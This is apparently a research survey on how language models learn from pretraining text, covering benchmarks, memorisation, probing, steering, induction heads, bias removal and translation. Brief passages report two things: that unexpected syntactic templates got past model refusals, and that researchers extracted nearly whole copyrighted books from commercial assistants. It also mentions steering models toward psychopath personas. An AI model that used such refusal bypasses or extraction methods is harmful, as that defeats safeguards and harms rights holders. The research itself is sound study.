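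Lin and colleagues found the same trend in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, whose largest model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. The trend in GPT-3 could have been an effect of the test's design, because they had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which would make that model look worse. They hadn't used GPT-Neo/J to filter the questions.

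The scoring could also have favoured small models, because uninformative answers such as "No comment" count as truthful and larger models gave more informative answers. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, which removed that advantage, but no model did significantly better than guessing.

The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these questions, so the form can't explain the trend. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These checks are good evidence that the models of 2021 had learned the myths and that the larger ones had learned them better.

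The trend has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's developers in January 2025, reported that recent base models seem to improve with scale, but left open whether this holds when models write their own answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Larger models may now be better at recognising a question about a myth and predicting the debunking that often follows. They may also have been trained on the test itself, since *BenchMarker* (2026) found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it checked were online. Some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date, as *HalluLens* (2025) notes.

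The multiple-choice version had another flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was a good guess. The developers replied that nearly all models did better with just two options, which suggests that the models hadn't been exploiting the extra ones. The developers still recommended a new version with one right and one wrong answer.

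*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that the answers in the new version also contain clues to which are right. A simple classifier using only six features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, separated right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy, or 62.5% without the negation count.

*BenchMarker* warns that success without the question can overstate this sort of flaw, because a capable model can often work out the question from the answers. That is a fair objection to studies that use language models, but not to a classifier that only counts features. Namjoo and colleagues concede that a question about a misconception often calls for a negative answer, but a model that favours negative answers could still score well with very little factual knowledge. They removed the most revealing pairs and kept 476 of the 790, on which their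 classifier did little better than chance.

### Answering from the form of a sentence

Models can similarly learn to rely on a sentence's form. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same template, but the second is nonsense. A model that has learned to link the template with geography may answer "France" to both.

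The researchers trained OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion weights on artificial data that linked each subject with its own templates. They then tested the models on questions that kept the template but changed the words, and on questions that kept the meaning but changed the template. The models often gave the expected answer when the template was familiar but the words were wrong, and did worse on sensible questions that used another subject's template. If every question about a place has the same form, the form predicts the type of answer as well as the meaning does, so relying on the meaning instead does not lower the training loss.

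Form and subject are surely much less closely linked in web text than in this artificial data. The experiment shows that training can teach the shortcut, but not how often ordinary pretraining does. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of it in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, using questions from a public collection of instruction data. They found that an unexpected template could sometimes get past a model's refusals. Both models had been post-trained, so we can't tell at which stage they learned the link.

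### Verbatim memorisation

Researchers test for memorised text by looking for long exact matches between a model's output and its training text, which requires no judgement about what is offensive or true. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined 1,800 passages the model had written that they suspected were memorised, and confirmed that more than 600 came word for word from GPT-2's training set (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). Some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, including details that appeared in only one training document.

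That study couldn't estimate how much of the training set GPT-2 had memorised, because the researchers had picked out the most likely passages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested models on samples of their training text instead. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training set. The rate rose with model size, the number of times a passage was repeated and the length of the context. The effect of repetition makes sense, because a passage that appears 100 times counts 100 times in the training loss.

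In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would reproduce each 50-token passage of a book exactly. Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of at least 50% to passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure for the similarly large first-generation Llama was 4.4%. Most of the books the researchers tested had much lower rates than Harry Potter.

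These matches can't be coincidences. A model that gives a 50-token passage a probability of 50% must give each token about 98.6% on average. If the average were 40%, which would be reasonable for unfamiliar text, the passage's probability would be about 1 in 10²⁰. It is less certain where the model learned the text, because it could have learned a famous passage from quotations on many web pages instead of from a copy of the book.

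Memorisation is unwanted only for some texts. A user who asks for a well-known poem or a standard software licence wants the exact words, and the model learns them the same way it learns someone's phone number.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial assistants in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They got only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue, so the low figure doesn't show that it had memorised less.

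## What is found inside trained models

A model can contain information that doesn't appear in its output, such as a memorised book that it refuses to continue, and two models can reach the same answer in different ways. Researchers therefore also inspect the numbers that a model computes while making a prediction.

### Reading activations and changing them

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and neurons add the results of calculations on the current token. The final total determines the probabilities for the next token.

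Probing tests whether a property can be read from these numbers. A researcher runs many texts through the model, records the activations and trains a small classifier on them to predict the property, such as whether a review is favourable. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In effect, it finds a direction in the space of activations along which the property varies.

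A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, so a probe can partly succeed even when the network has learned nothing. A complicated probe may also learn to compute the property it is meant to detect.

Intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change some activations while the model runs and check how the output changes. For example, *It's How You Ask* (2026) swapped activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in gender-associated wording. Swaps in the first eight of 28 layers changed the output most. Other interventions set a neuron to zero or add a chosen vector to the residual stream.

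### A unit that tracks sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English is roughly one character. They then trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the network's 4,096 units, and noticed that nearly all of its accuracy came from one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on that unit was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. The network developed this unit without sentiment labels, though the researchers needed labels to find it.

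The researchers also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. At the positive setting, the model wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative setting, "A waste of time and money." The unit clearly influenced the text but did not fully control its sentiment, since some of the negative reviews contained praise.

Prediction would produce such a unit because tracking sentiment lowers the loss. Someone who has complained for three sentences will probably go on complaining. The training text consisted entirely of reviews, though, where sentiment is unusually useful. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the classifier hardly improved with more labelled examples. The researchers suspect that the model lacked concepts such as hospitality, which rarely come up in product reviews.

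### A board reconstructed from moves

In the game Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. They trained a second model without any games that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been relying on memorised games.

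The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20%.

To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe indicated that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in the model's training data.

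*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why the linear probes had done badly. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so "black" and "white" were the wrong labels. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe was 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong thing.

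Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model had often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Altering the board still changed its moves, so the model seems to use the board but also to have at least one other method. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

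These results are strong evidence that predicting text can teach a model about the process that produced it. But Othello is a favourable case, because the state of the board determines every legal move. Most web text doesn't depend as completely on such a small set of facts.

### How a model copies a pattern

Researchers have also traced how transformers continue a repeated sequence. Take the words "kettle piano cloud kettle". The likely continuation is "piano", and Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, describe how a transformer gets there:

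1. An attention head passes information about each token to the one after it. The activations for "piano" now record that "kettle" came before.
2. At the second "kettle", another attention head, called an induction head, attends to any earlier token that followed a "kettle". Here that is "piano".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "piano".

An induction head's copying works on random words, so the model can't be relying on a familiar phrase. The copying also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so an induction head should copy an insult as readily as a name.

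Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022 that induction heads appear suddenly during training, at the same time as loss drops sharply and in-context learning improves. They proposed that these heads were responsible for a wide range of in-context abilities. Plain copying can't account for everything, however, because the same word often has several possible successors. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and ends with "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", but one in a later layer attended more to "Antonio".

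Saanum and colleagues also switched off all the induction heads while models predicted random sequences with nested patterns. Two small Qwen models fell to chance level, and a third, with 3 billion weights, did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This comparison matters because removing a large part of any network might do some harm.

The mechanism can be very compact. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of six models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion, to identify two dimensions of each model's residual stream. The residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions. Deleting those two dimensions in each model removed 82–96% of its ability to copy in this way. Copying therefore depends on these dimensions, but they may have other uses too.

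### Vectors that carry a task

Copying can't complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. In 2024, Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry information about the task itself. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the method and applies it to capitals, antonyms and French translation, among other tasks:

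1. Run the model on many prompts that contain solved examples of one task.
2. Record the outputs of the important heads, average them over the prompts and add them together. The result is a function vector.
3. Add this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without any examples. Given only "Japan:", the model should now tend to answer "Tokyo".

The vector replaces the evidence about which task to do, but it doesn't contain a list of capitals, so the model must still retrieve "Tokyo" from its weights. This fits the Bayesian account, in which solved examples raise the probability of one hidden task over the others.

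According to Şahin and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that these heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. Şahin and colleagues themselves found that models can learn such tasks even when training does little to reward copying.

However, a single portable vector is at best part of how models represent tasks. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method that takes a "task vector" directly from the residual stream, and notes that the vector only partly reproduces the effect of real examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only when taken from the colons just before an answer. The researchers couldn't get them to work at all in Gemma 3.

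### Why a predictor would track truth

Probes can also separate true statements from false ones. In many models, the same probe classifies "2 + 2 = 4" as true and "The capital city of France is Rome" as false. "True" here means roughly "consistent with most of the training text", so a probe could well classify a popular myth as true.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that truth directions arise because false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened. If an article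 accurately reported that a minister did not resign, the resignation would get the label.

Their theory is easiest to see in an artificial text. Each passage makes two statements, which are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both have random answers. If there are many possible answers, a model that can tell which kind of passage it is in lowers its loss on the second answer by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

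The entropy of whether a passage is correct is 0.69 nats when half the passages are correct and only 0.056 when 99% are. Small transformers still learned to distinguish true from false passages at 99%. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a probe could separate the two kinds of passage only after about 7,500. At around the same time, the models began to give the correct answer less probability after a false statement.

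Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same sequence in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary text. The probe had to tell whether the preceding statements were true:

| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two abilities overlap much more here than in the artificial text, perhaps because a real model's training text keeps introducing new facts. In the small transformers, a step that rescales the activations made true and false passages separable. The researchers found no sign of this in Pythia, so large models probably compute truth differently.

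They also tested Llama 3 8B on questions about which languages people speak. The probability it gave the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. When the researchers added a vector pointing from "false" to "true", that probability tended to rise again, despite the false statements. So the model had the right answer available but gave it less weight after false statements, much as the theory of careful and careless writers predicts. Information in the model that can help someone detect a falsehood can also lead the model to write another.

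### Steering as a change of belief

Adding a vector in this way is called activation steering. Researchers often build the vector by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering and prompting both change the probability the model gives to a concept or persona:

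log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b reflects how likely the persona was to begin with, m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The other symbols are fitted constants. Steering changes the starting odds, and examples count as evidence, as they did for "translate" over "copy", except that each additional one counts for less.

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the persona reaches even odds after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. Steering with strength 1 raises the starting log odds to −4, so 16 examples are enough. Steering equally strongly in the opposite direction lowers them to −8, so 64 examples are needed. Near even odds, a small change in either the prompt or the steering can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

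Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts that demonstrated personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The model had to say whether it would make various statements. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The formula also predicted well how many examples would bring out each persona.

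The close fit doesn't show that the model stores a starting probability separately from the evidence, because the formula just adds the terms together. The researchers treat steering as a change in the starting odds because it has the same effect whatever the prompt. The formula fits average behaviour, and it stops fitting when steering is very strong. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The models tested were assistants, so post-training partly explains why they tend not to sound like psychopaths. Researchers have also linked persona directions to emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely.

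### Trying to remove a stereotype

Gender is a good test of whether researchers can remove an unwanted regularity they have found. *Beyond Components* (2025) replaced a model's activations along several gender directions with the average for the opposite gender and amplified them, which almost completely reversed the model's choice between "he" and "she". But the model needs some gender signal to write correctly about a king or a sister.

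In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared prompts such as "The woman is nice, isn't", where "she" is correct, with prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", where "she" reflects a stereotype. For each type of prompt, they found the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The sets overlapped heavily, and in Llama-3.1-8B, the connections for guessing gender from a stereotyped word also fully reproduced the model's performance at guessing it from a pronoun.

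They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped guesses. The table shows the average probability of each answer:

| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

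For the nurse, a shift towards "they" is arguably what a developer wants. But deleting the neurons also reduced the share of factual prompts on which the model preferred the right answer, from 100% to about 90%. A test containing only stereotypes would not have shown this drop. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotyped gender are severely entangled, and that deleting neurons is an unreliable remedy. The overlap is not total, since the stereotyped answers lost nearly twice as much probability as the factual ones.

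*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) found similar side effects in GPT-2 and Llama 2. Removing the components behind biased outputs also made the models worse at recognising names and judging grammar. The relevant components changed after further training, even on unrelated material, so earlier findings about which ones matter can become outdated. Even when a component affects bias, intervening there may not reduce the bias well. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process images as well as text, and found only a weak correlation (0.33) between a layer's measured effect on gender bias and how well intervening there reduced it.

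Wanted and unwanted regularities are stored in the same kinds of structure, but they can still be separable. For example, a researcher can move activations along one direction without moving them along another at right angles to it. Separation is harder when a useful ability and an unwanted habit share components, as they do for gender. The nurse prompt and the woman prompt both end with a choice between "she" and "he", so deleting the components that make that choice will harm performance on both. Weakening the earlier step at which "nurse" produces a gender signal would probably be better. Veloso and Schütze cite attempts to remove stereotyped signals while keeping factual ones, and any such edit needs testing on both kinds of prompt.

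## Tracing abilities to the text that taught them

Looking inside a model can show that it represents a task, but not which documents it learned the task from. To find out, researchers can count how often relevant passages occur in the training text, estimate how much each document affected an answer, or retrain the model without some of the text. Translation is the clearest case, partly because it is easy to tell which documents should teach it.

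### Translation

GPT-2 could translate a little French, although its developers had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data. Radford and colleagues still found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of WebText, or one part in 4,000. The model might have learned some French and some English separately and then matched the two, or it might have learned from the few places where someone had written a phrase in both languages, such as a quotation in which a speaker named Burr gives "parfum" as the French for "perfume".

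*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) counted such accidental bilingual text in the training data of PaLM, a much larger Google model. According to the summary in *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025), PaLM's ability to translate correlated closely with the amount of bilingual text, especially translated pairs. This correlation could arise because languages with many translations online also have more text of every other kind. But the study also found that models trained without the bilingual text lost the ability to translate between English and languages in non-Latin scripts.

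Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more thoroughly in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They paired English with French, German and Spanish, using 60 billion tokens of web text in each language. To find the mixed documents, they had a program estimate the language of each sentence and flag any document with more than a small amount of a second language (roughly 2% of the text). A language model then checked the flagged documents, confirmed that about 2% of the corpus really was bilingual, and sorted those documents into three types:

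- **Parallel (14%):** The same content appears in both languages, as in an Airbnb listing, a dictionary or a French doctoral thesis with an English abstract.
- **Code-switching (72%):** The languages mix without translating each other. Many of these documents came from Pinterest and discussion forums.
- **Miscellaneous (14%):** The two languages have nothing to do with each other. One English page about forest fires contained a French notice about updating Flash Player.

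Shao and colleagues trained four models from scratch for each language pair. Each model had 1.35 billion weights and received the same amount of training. The table shows the models' translation BLEU scores with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Training text | Average of six directions | English to German | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 | 5.0 | 15.3 |
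| Only parallel documents restored | 20.2 | 17.0 | 28.8 |
| Only code-switched documents restored | 12.4 | 4.6 | 18.7 |

These are the published averages. For the last three rows, the six scores actually average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8 respectively, but this doesn't change the pattern.

Parallel documents make up only about 0.3% of the corpus, but restoring them brought back most of the lost performance. Code-switched documents helped much less, even though there were five times as many, so the model needs passages paired with their translations, not just more mixed text. This is strong evidence for Radford and colleagues' original idea that a model learns a task from demonstrations of it in ordinary pages.

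The models without parallel text often failed to write in the requested language, and they translated less accurately when they succeeded. When asked for German, the model trained without mixed documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Most of its other outputs repeated the English. Even when it wrote German, its BLEU score was 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on everything. It tended to convey the general meaning but miss details. For example, it left out "immediately" from a sentence about students receiving a grant, and translated a man's "kids" as "Familie" (family).

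Other abilities hardly changed. When models had to read a passage in one language and answer in another, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. On a similar test where the answer was in the same language as the passage, accuracy rose slightly. Scores on reasoning and comprehension tests mostly stayed within a few points. Some of these scores are weak evidence because small models do badly on the tests. On the German version of ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the model trained on everything scored 22.9%, which is no better than guessing, so the test could not show a loss of ability. But the result also held on tests where the models beat chance, such as HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

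Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. They took a sentence in one language and checked whether its translation had the most similar activations among 3,000 candidates. In a middle layer, it did 93.7% of the time for the ordinary model and 92.5% for the one trained without mixed documents. The same test on single words gave 68.7% and 55.1%, and the gap was wider in an earlier layer. A model can apparently learn from separate English and French text that two sentences mean roughly the same thing. That may be enough for answering questions, but translation also requires matching individual words across the two languages.

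The model trained without mixed documents could still translate a little. Some of this ability may come from text that the filter missed. A long English article with one French word, like the one quoting Burr, would probably have stayed in the corpus.

A developer could easily remove parallel documents by accident, because pages in two languages look messy and filtering them out would barely change scores on most benchmarks.

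### When the translations appear

Qorib and colleagues took the opposite approach and added parallel text on purpose. They trained models with 1.1 billion weights on mostly English text, and inserted about 4.5 billion tokens of English sentences paired with Indonesian or Chinese ones at different points in training. These are the BLEU scores for Indonesian without any examples in the prompt:

| Placement of the translated sentences | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English |
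|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Throughout, but away from their translations | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| Only at the start | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Throughout, next to their translations | 22.0 | 27.5 |
| Only at the end | 35.9 | 35.4 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare because those two models trained on the same sentences. For one model, the researchers shuffled the English sentences so that each foreign sentence was next to a random English one. That model learned to translate somewhat into English but hardly at all into Indonesian. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' result and rules out the possibility that parallel documents help only because they are better written.

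The benefit was also narrow. Models that Qorib and colleagues trained to translate in one direction couldn't translate in the other.

Qorib and colleagues conclude that parallel text at the start is wasted because the model forgets it during the rest of training. This is probably right, but the table may understate the forgetting. For each setting, they reported the saved version of the model that translated best on a separate set of sentences. For the "only at the start" setting, that version scored 25.7% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25% and the other models scored 42–48%. A model that had finished training on more than 100 billion tokens of mostly English text would surely score higher, so this version must come from early in training. If so, later versions translated even worse. This version's score into Indonesian rose from 7.4 with no examples in the prompt to 25.4 with five, so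 it had learned a good deal more than the zero-shot score suggests.

The order of the text doesn't always matter in this way. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a corpus in which every English document had a machine translation into French. It compared models trained on each document joined to its translation with models trained on the same documents separately. After 120 billion tokens, training only on separate documents gave a BLEU score of 19.3, and training only on joined documents gave 14.2. The best result, 34.0, came from using joined documents for the first 100 billion tokens and separate ones for the last 20 billion.

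This seems to contradict the advice to put parallel text last, but the later training in this experiment was short and still contained as much French as English. In Qorib and colleagues' experiment, the later text was more than 80% English and only about 0.2% Indonesian. A model may keep its ability to translate as long as its training continues to include both languages, even without more translations. Neither experiment tested this directly.

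### Copying before translating

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model learned to translate. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on nine languages and saved it 200 times, once every 185 million tokens. They did not deliberately add parallel text, although the web pages in the training data contained a little. They asked each saved version to translate single words, with five solved examples in the prompt.

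For the first 11 billion tokens or so, the model mostly copied. At first it often repeated a word from the examples. Later it more often repeated the word it was supposed to translate, which is still wrong but shows that it was attending to the right part of the prompt. At the peak, more than half of its outputs were mistaken copies. Copying is a reasonable early strategy, because related languages share many words. For example, the Spanish "incorrectamente" is the same in Portuguese. But copying can also mislead a model more subtly. Asked for the French for "irrtümlich" (German for "mistaken"), the model copied the first few letters and wrote "irréparable".

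After about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and copying errors declined. By the end of training, it translated 32% of words correctly and was still improving.

The ability had started to form before it showed in the model's answers. Körner and colleagues combined the first and last layers of the finished model with the middle layers of an earlier version. With middle layers from halfway through training, this hybrid reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy. The middle layers had already learned most of what they needed, but the rest of the model couldn't yet use it. A researcher who tested only the model's outputs would therefore date the learning too late, and might look in the wrong part of the training data for the text that caused it.

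The models that Shao and colleagues trained without parallel text often repeated the English. They look somewhat like models that never got past the copying phase, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The text that teaches a model to learn from examples is harder to identify. Few web pages contain anything like a few-shot prompt, which is the puzzle that led Xie and colleagues to their Bayesian theory. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that ordinary text contains a looser equivalent, which they call a parallel structure. This is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In one of their examples, a medical article contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases go from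 mortality to a year, so the first works as a rough solved example for the second.

To find these structures automatically, the researchers used the idea that practice on one example of a task should help with another. They trained GPT-2 for a single step on the earlier phrases and measured

strength = log p(later token | its context, after the step) − log p(later token | its context, before the step)

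If the probability of "2013" rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the strength is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The pairs with the greatest strength counted as parallel structures. Besides repeated phrases, these included layouts, grammatical patterns and pairs that require knowledge, such as a basketball player's name followed by the player's position. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Accuracy above chance fell by an average of 51% compared with models trained on clean text. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by about 2%.

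The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Loss of the skills themselves:** When they trained the damaged models directly on 128 examples of each task, the models did as well as those with random damage. They could still learn to change a verb's tense, but they had become worse at picking up the task from a prompt.
- **Exact repetition:** When the researchers left repeated phrases alone and damaged only the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 38%.
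- **Long-range connections in general:** Damaging tokens that depend on distant text but aren't part of a parallel structure reduced accuracy by 17.5%.

An important weakness of the experiment is that GPT-2 could already learn from examples. By putting random tokens where a pattern should have continued, Chen and colleagues taught it that patterns don't continue. They used this method because they couldn't afford to train from scratch, and they say it is more aggressive than leaving the tokens out. The experiment shows that a model can unlearn in-context learning from such text, which is weaker evidence about where the ability came from. The search is also a bit circular, because it selects tokens that are easier to predict after learning from earlier text, and these are more or less the tokens that reward in-context learning.

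### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues avoided the first problem by training from scratch. They wanted to know whether a model has to become good at copying before it can learn other things from a prompt. Researchers had suspected this because induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

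HAPAX changes which tokens count in the loss, but the model still reads every token of the unaltered text. If a pair of neighbouring tokens appeared earlier in the passage, the second token of the repeated pair doesn't count. In a Harry Potter book, a model would be trained to predict "Dursleys" after "the" the first time, but not when the pair appears again. The rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, which shows how much of ordinary text a model can predict by copying.

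The researchers trained one model with 1 billion weights this way and another normally, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. To test whether having fewer tokens to learn from explained the drop, they trained a third model, dropping the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the model with random dropping with 93.5%, and the HAPAX model with 13.3%.

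They then tested the two main models on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. They therefore also ran a version in which it never appeared there.

| Tasks | Normal model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34, ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
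| All 34, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, ordinary prompts | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer kept out of the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

On ordinary prompts the models were about equally accurate overall, but the HAPAX model was clearly better when copying couldn't help. The last two rows show that most of the normal model's success on those tasks must have come from repeating answers it had just seen, and this copying made it much less accurate when the prompt didn't contain the right answer.

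So a model can learn to do new tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that parallel structures other than repetitions matter, because HAPAX leaves those in the loss. Copying may still play a part, since the HAPAX model could still copy to some extent. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that treats similar tokens as repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed more than half of the tokens from the loss and lowered scores on ordinary prompts. But when the answer was kept out, the model still did better than the normal one on most of the tasks where they differed significantly.

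Accuracy is low, at about 20% overall and 4–6% for translating single words, so these results provide little evidence about harder tasks. The main comparison also used only one random seed, or starting point, per model, though two further runs and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added copying practice early in training by mixing in sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by the same 20 tokens again. This made induction heads more active but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance in models with up to 1 billion weights. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model trained only on natural text did best. Switching off the strongest induction heads also did the most harm to the models trained only on natural text. A model can evidently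 develop more of a mechanism without coming to depend on it, which is a good reason not to judge a change in training text only by its effect on the model's internals.

### Reasoning and familiar numbers

A model could get 24 × 18 right because it has learned to multiply or because it has often seen these numbers together. The searches of GPT-3's training text found few complete arithmetic problems, but Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that a model could also benefit from much simpler patterns. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, a public collection of text, and tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model trained on that collection.

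With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplication problems right on average. But its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training text than when it was among the least common tenth. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between problems starting with 24 and those starting with 23. On addition problems, the model got 88% right, and the gap between the most and least common tenths was 17 points. If the model had learned a general method of multiplying, its accuracy wouldn't depend on how common a number was.

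Converting decades into years was an exception. After eight examples, GPT-J did it almost perfectly, and it was as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones. The task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, so the model had probably learned the rule.

Razeghi and colleagues say they aren't making a causal claim, and they are right not to. Common numbers tend to be round or small, which makes them easier to multiply by any method. Showing that frequency itself matters would require changing how often a number appears in the training text and training the model again.

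### Estimating a document's influence

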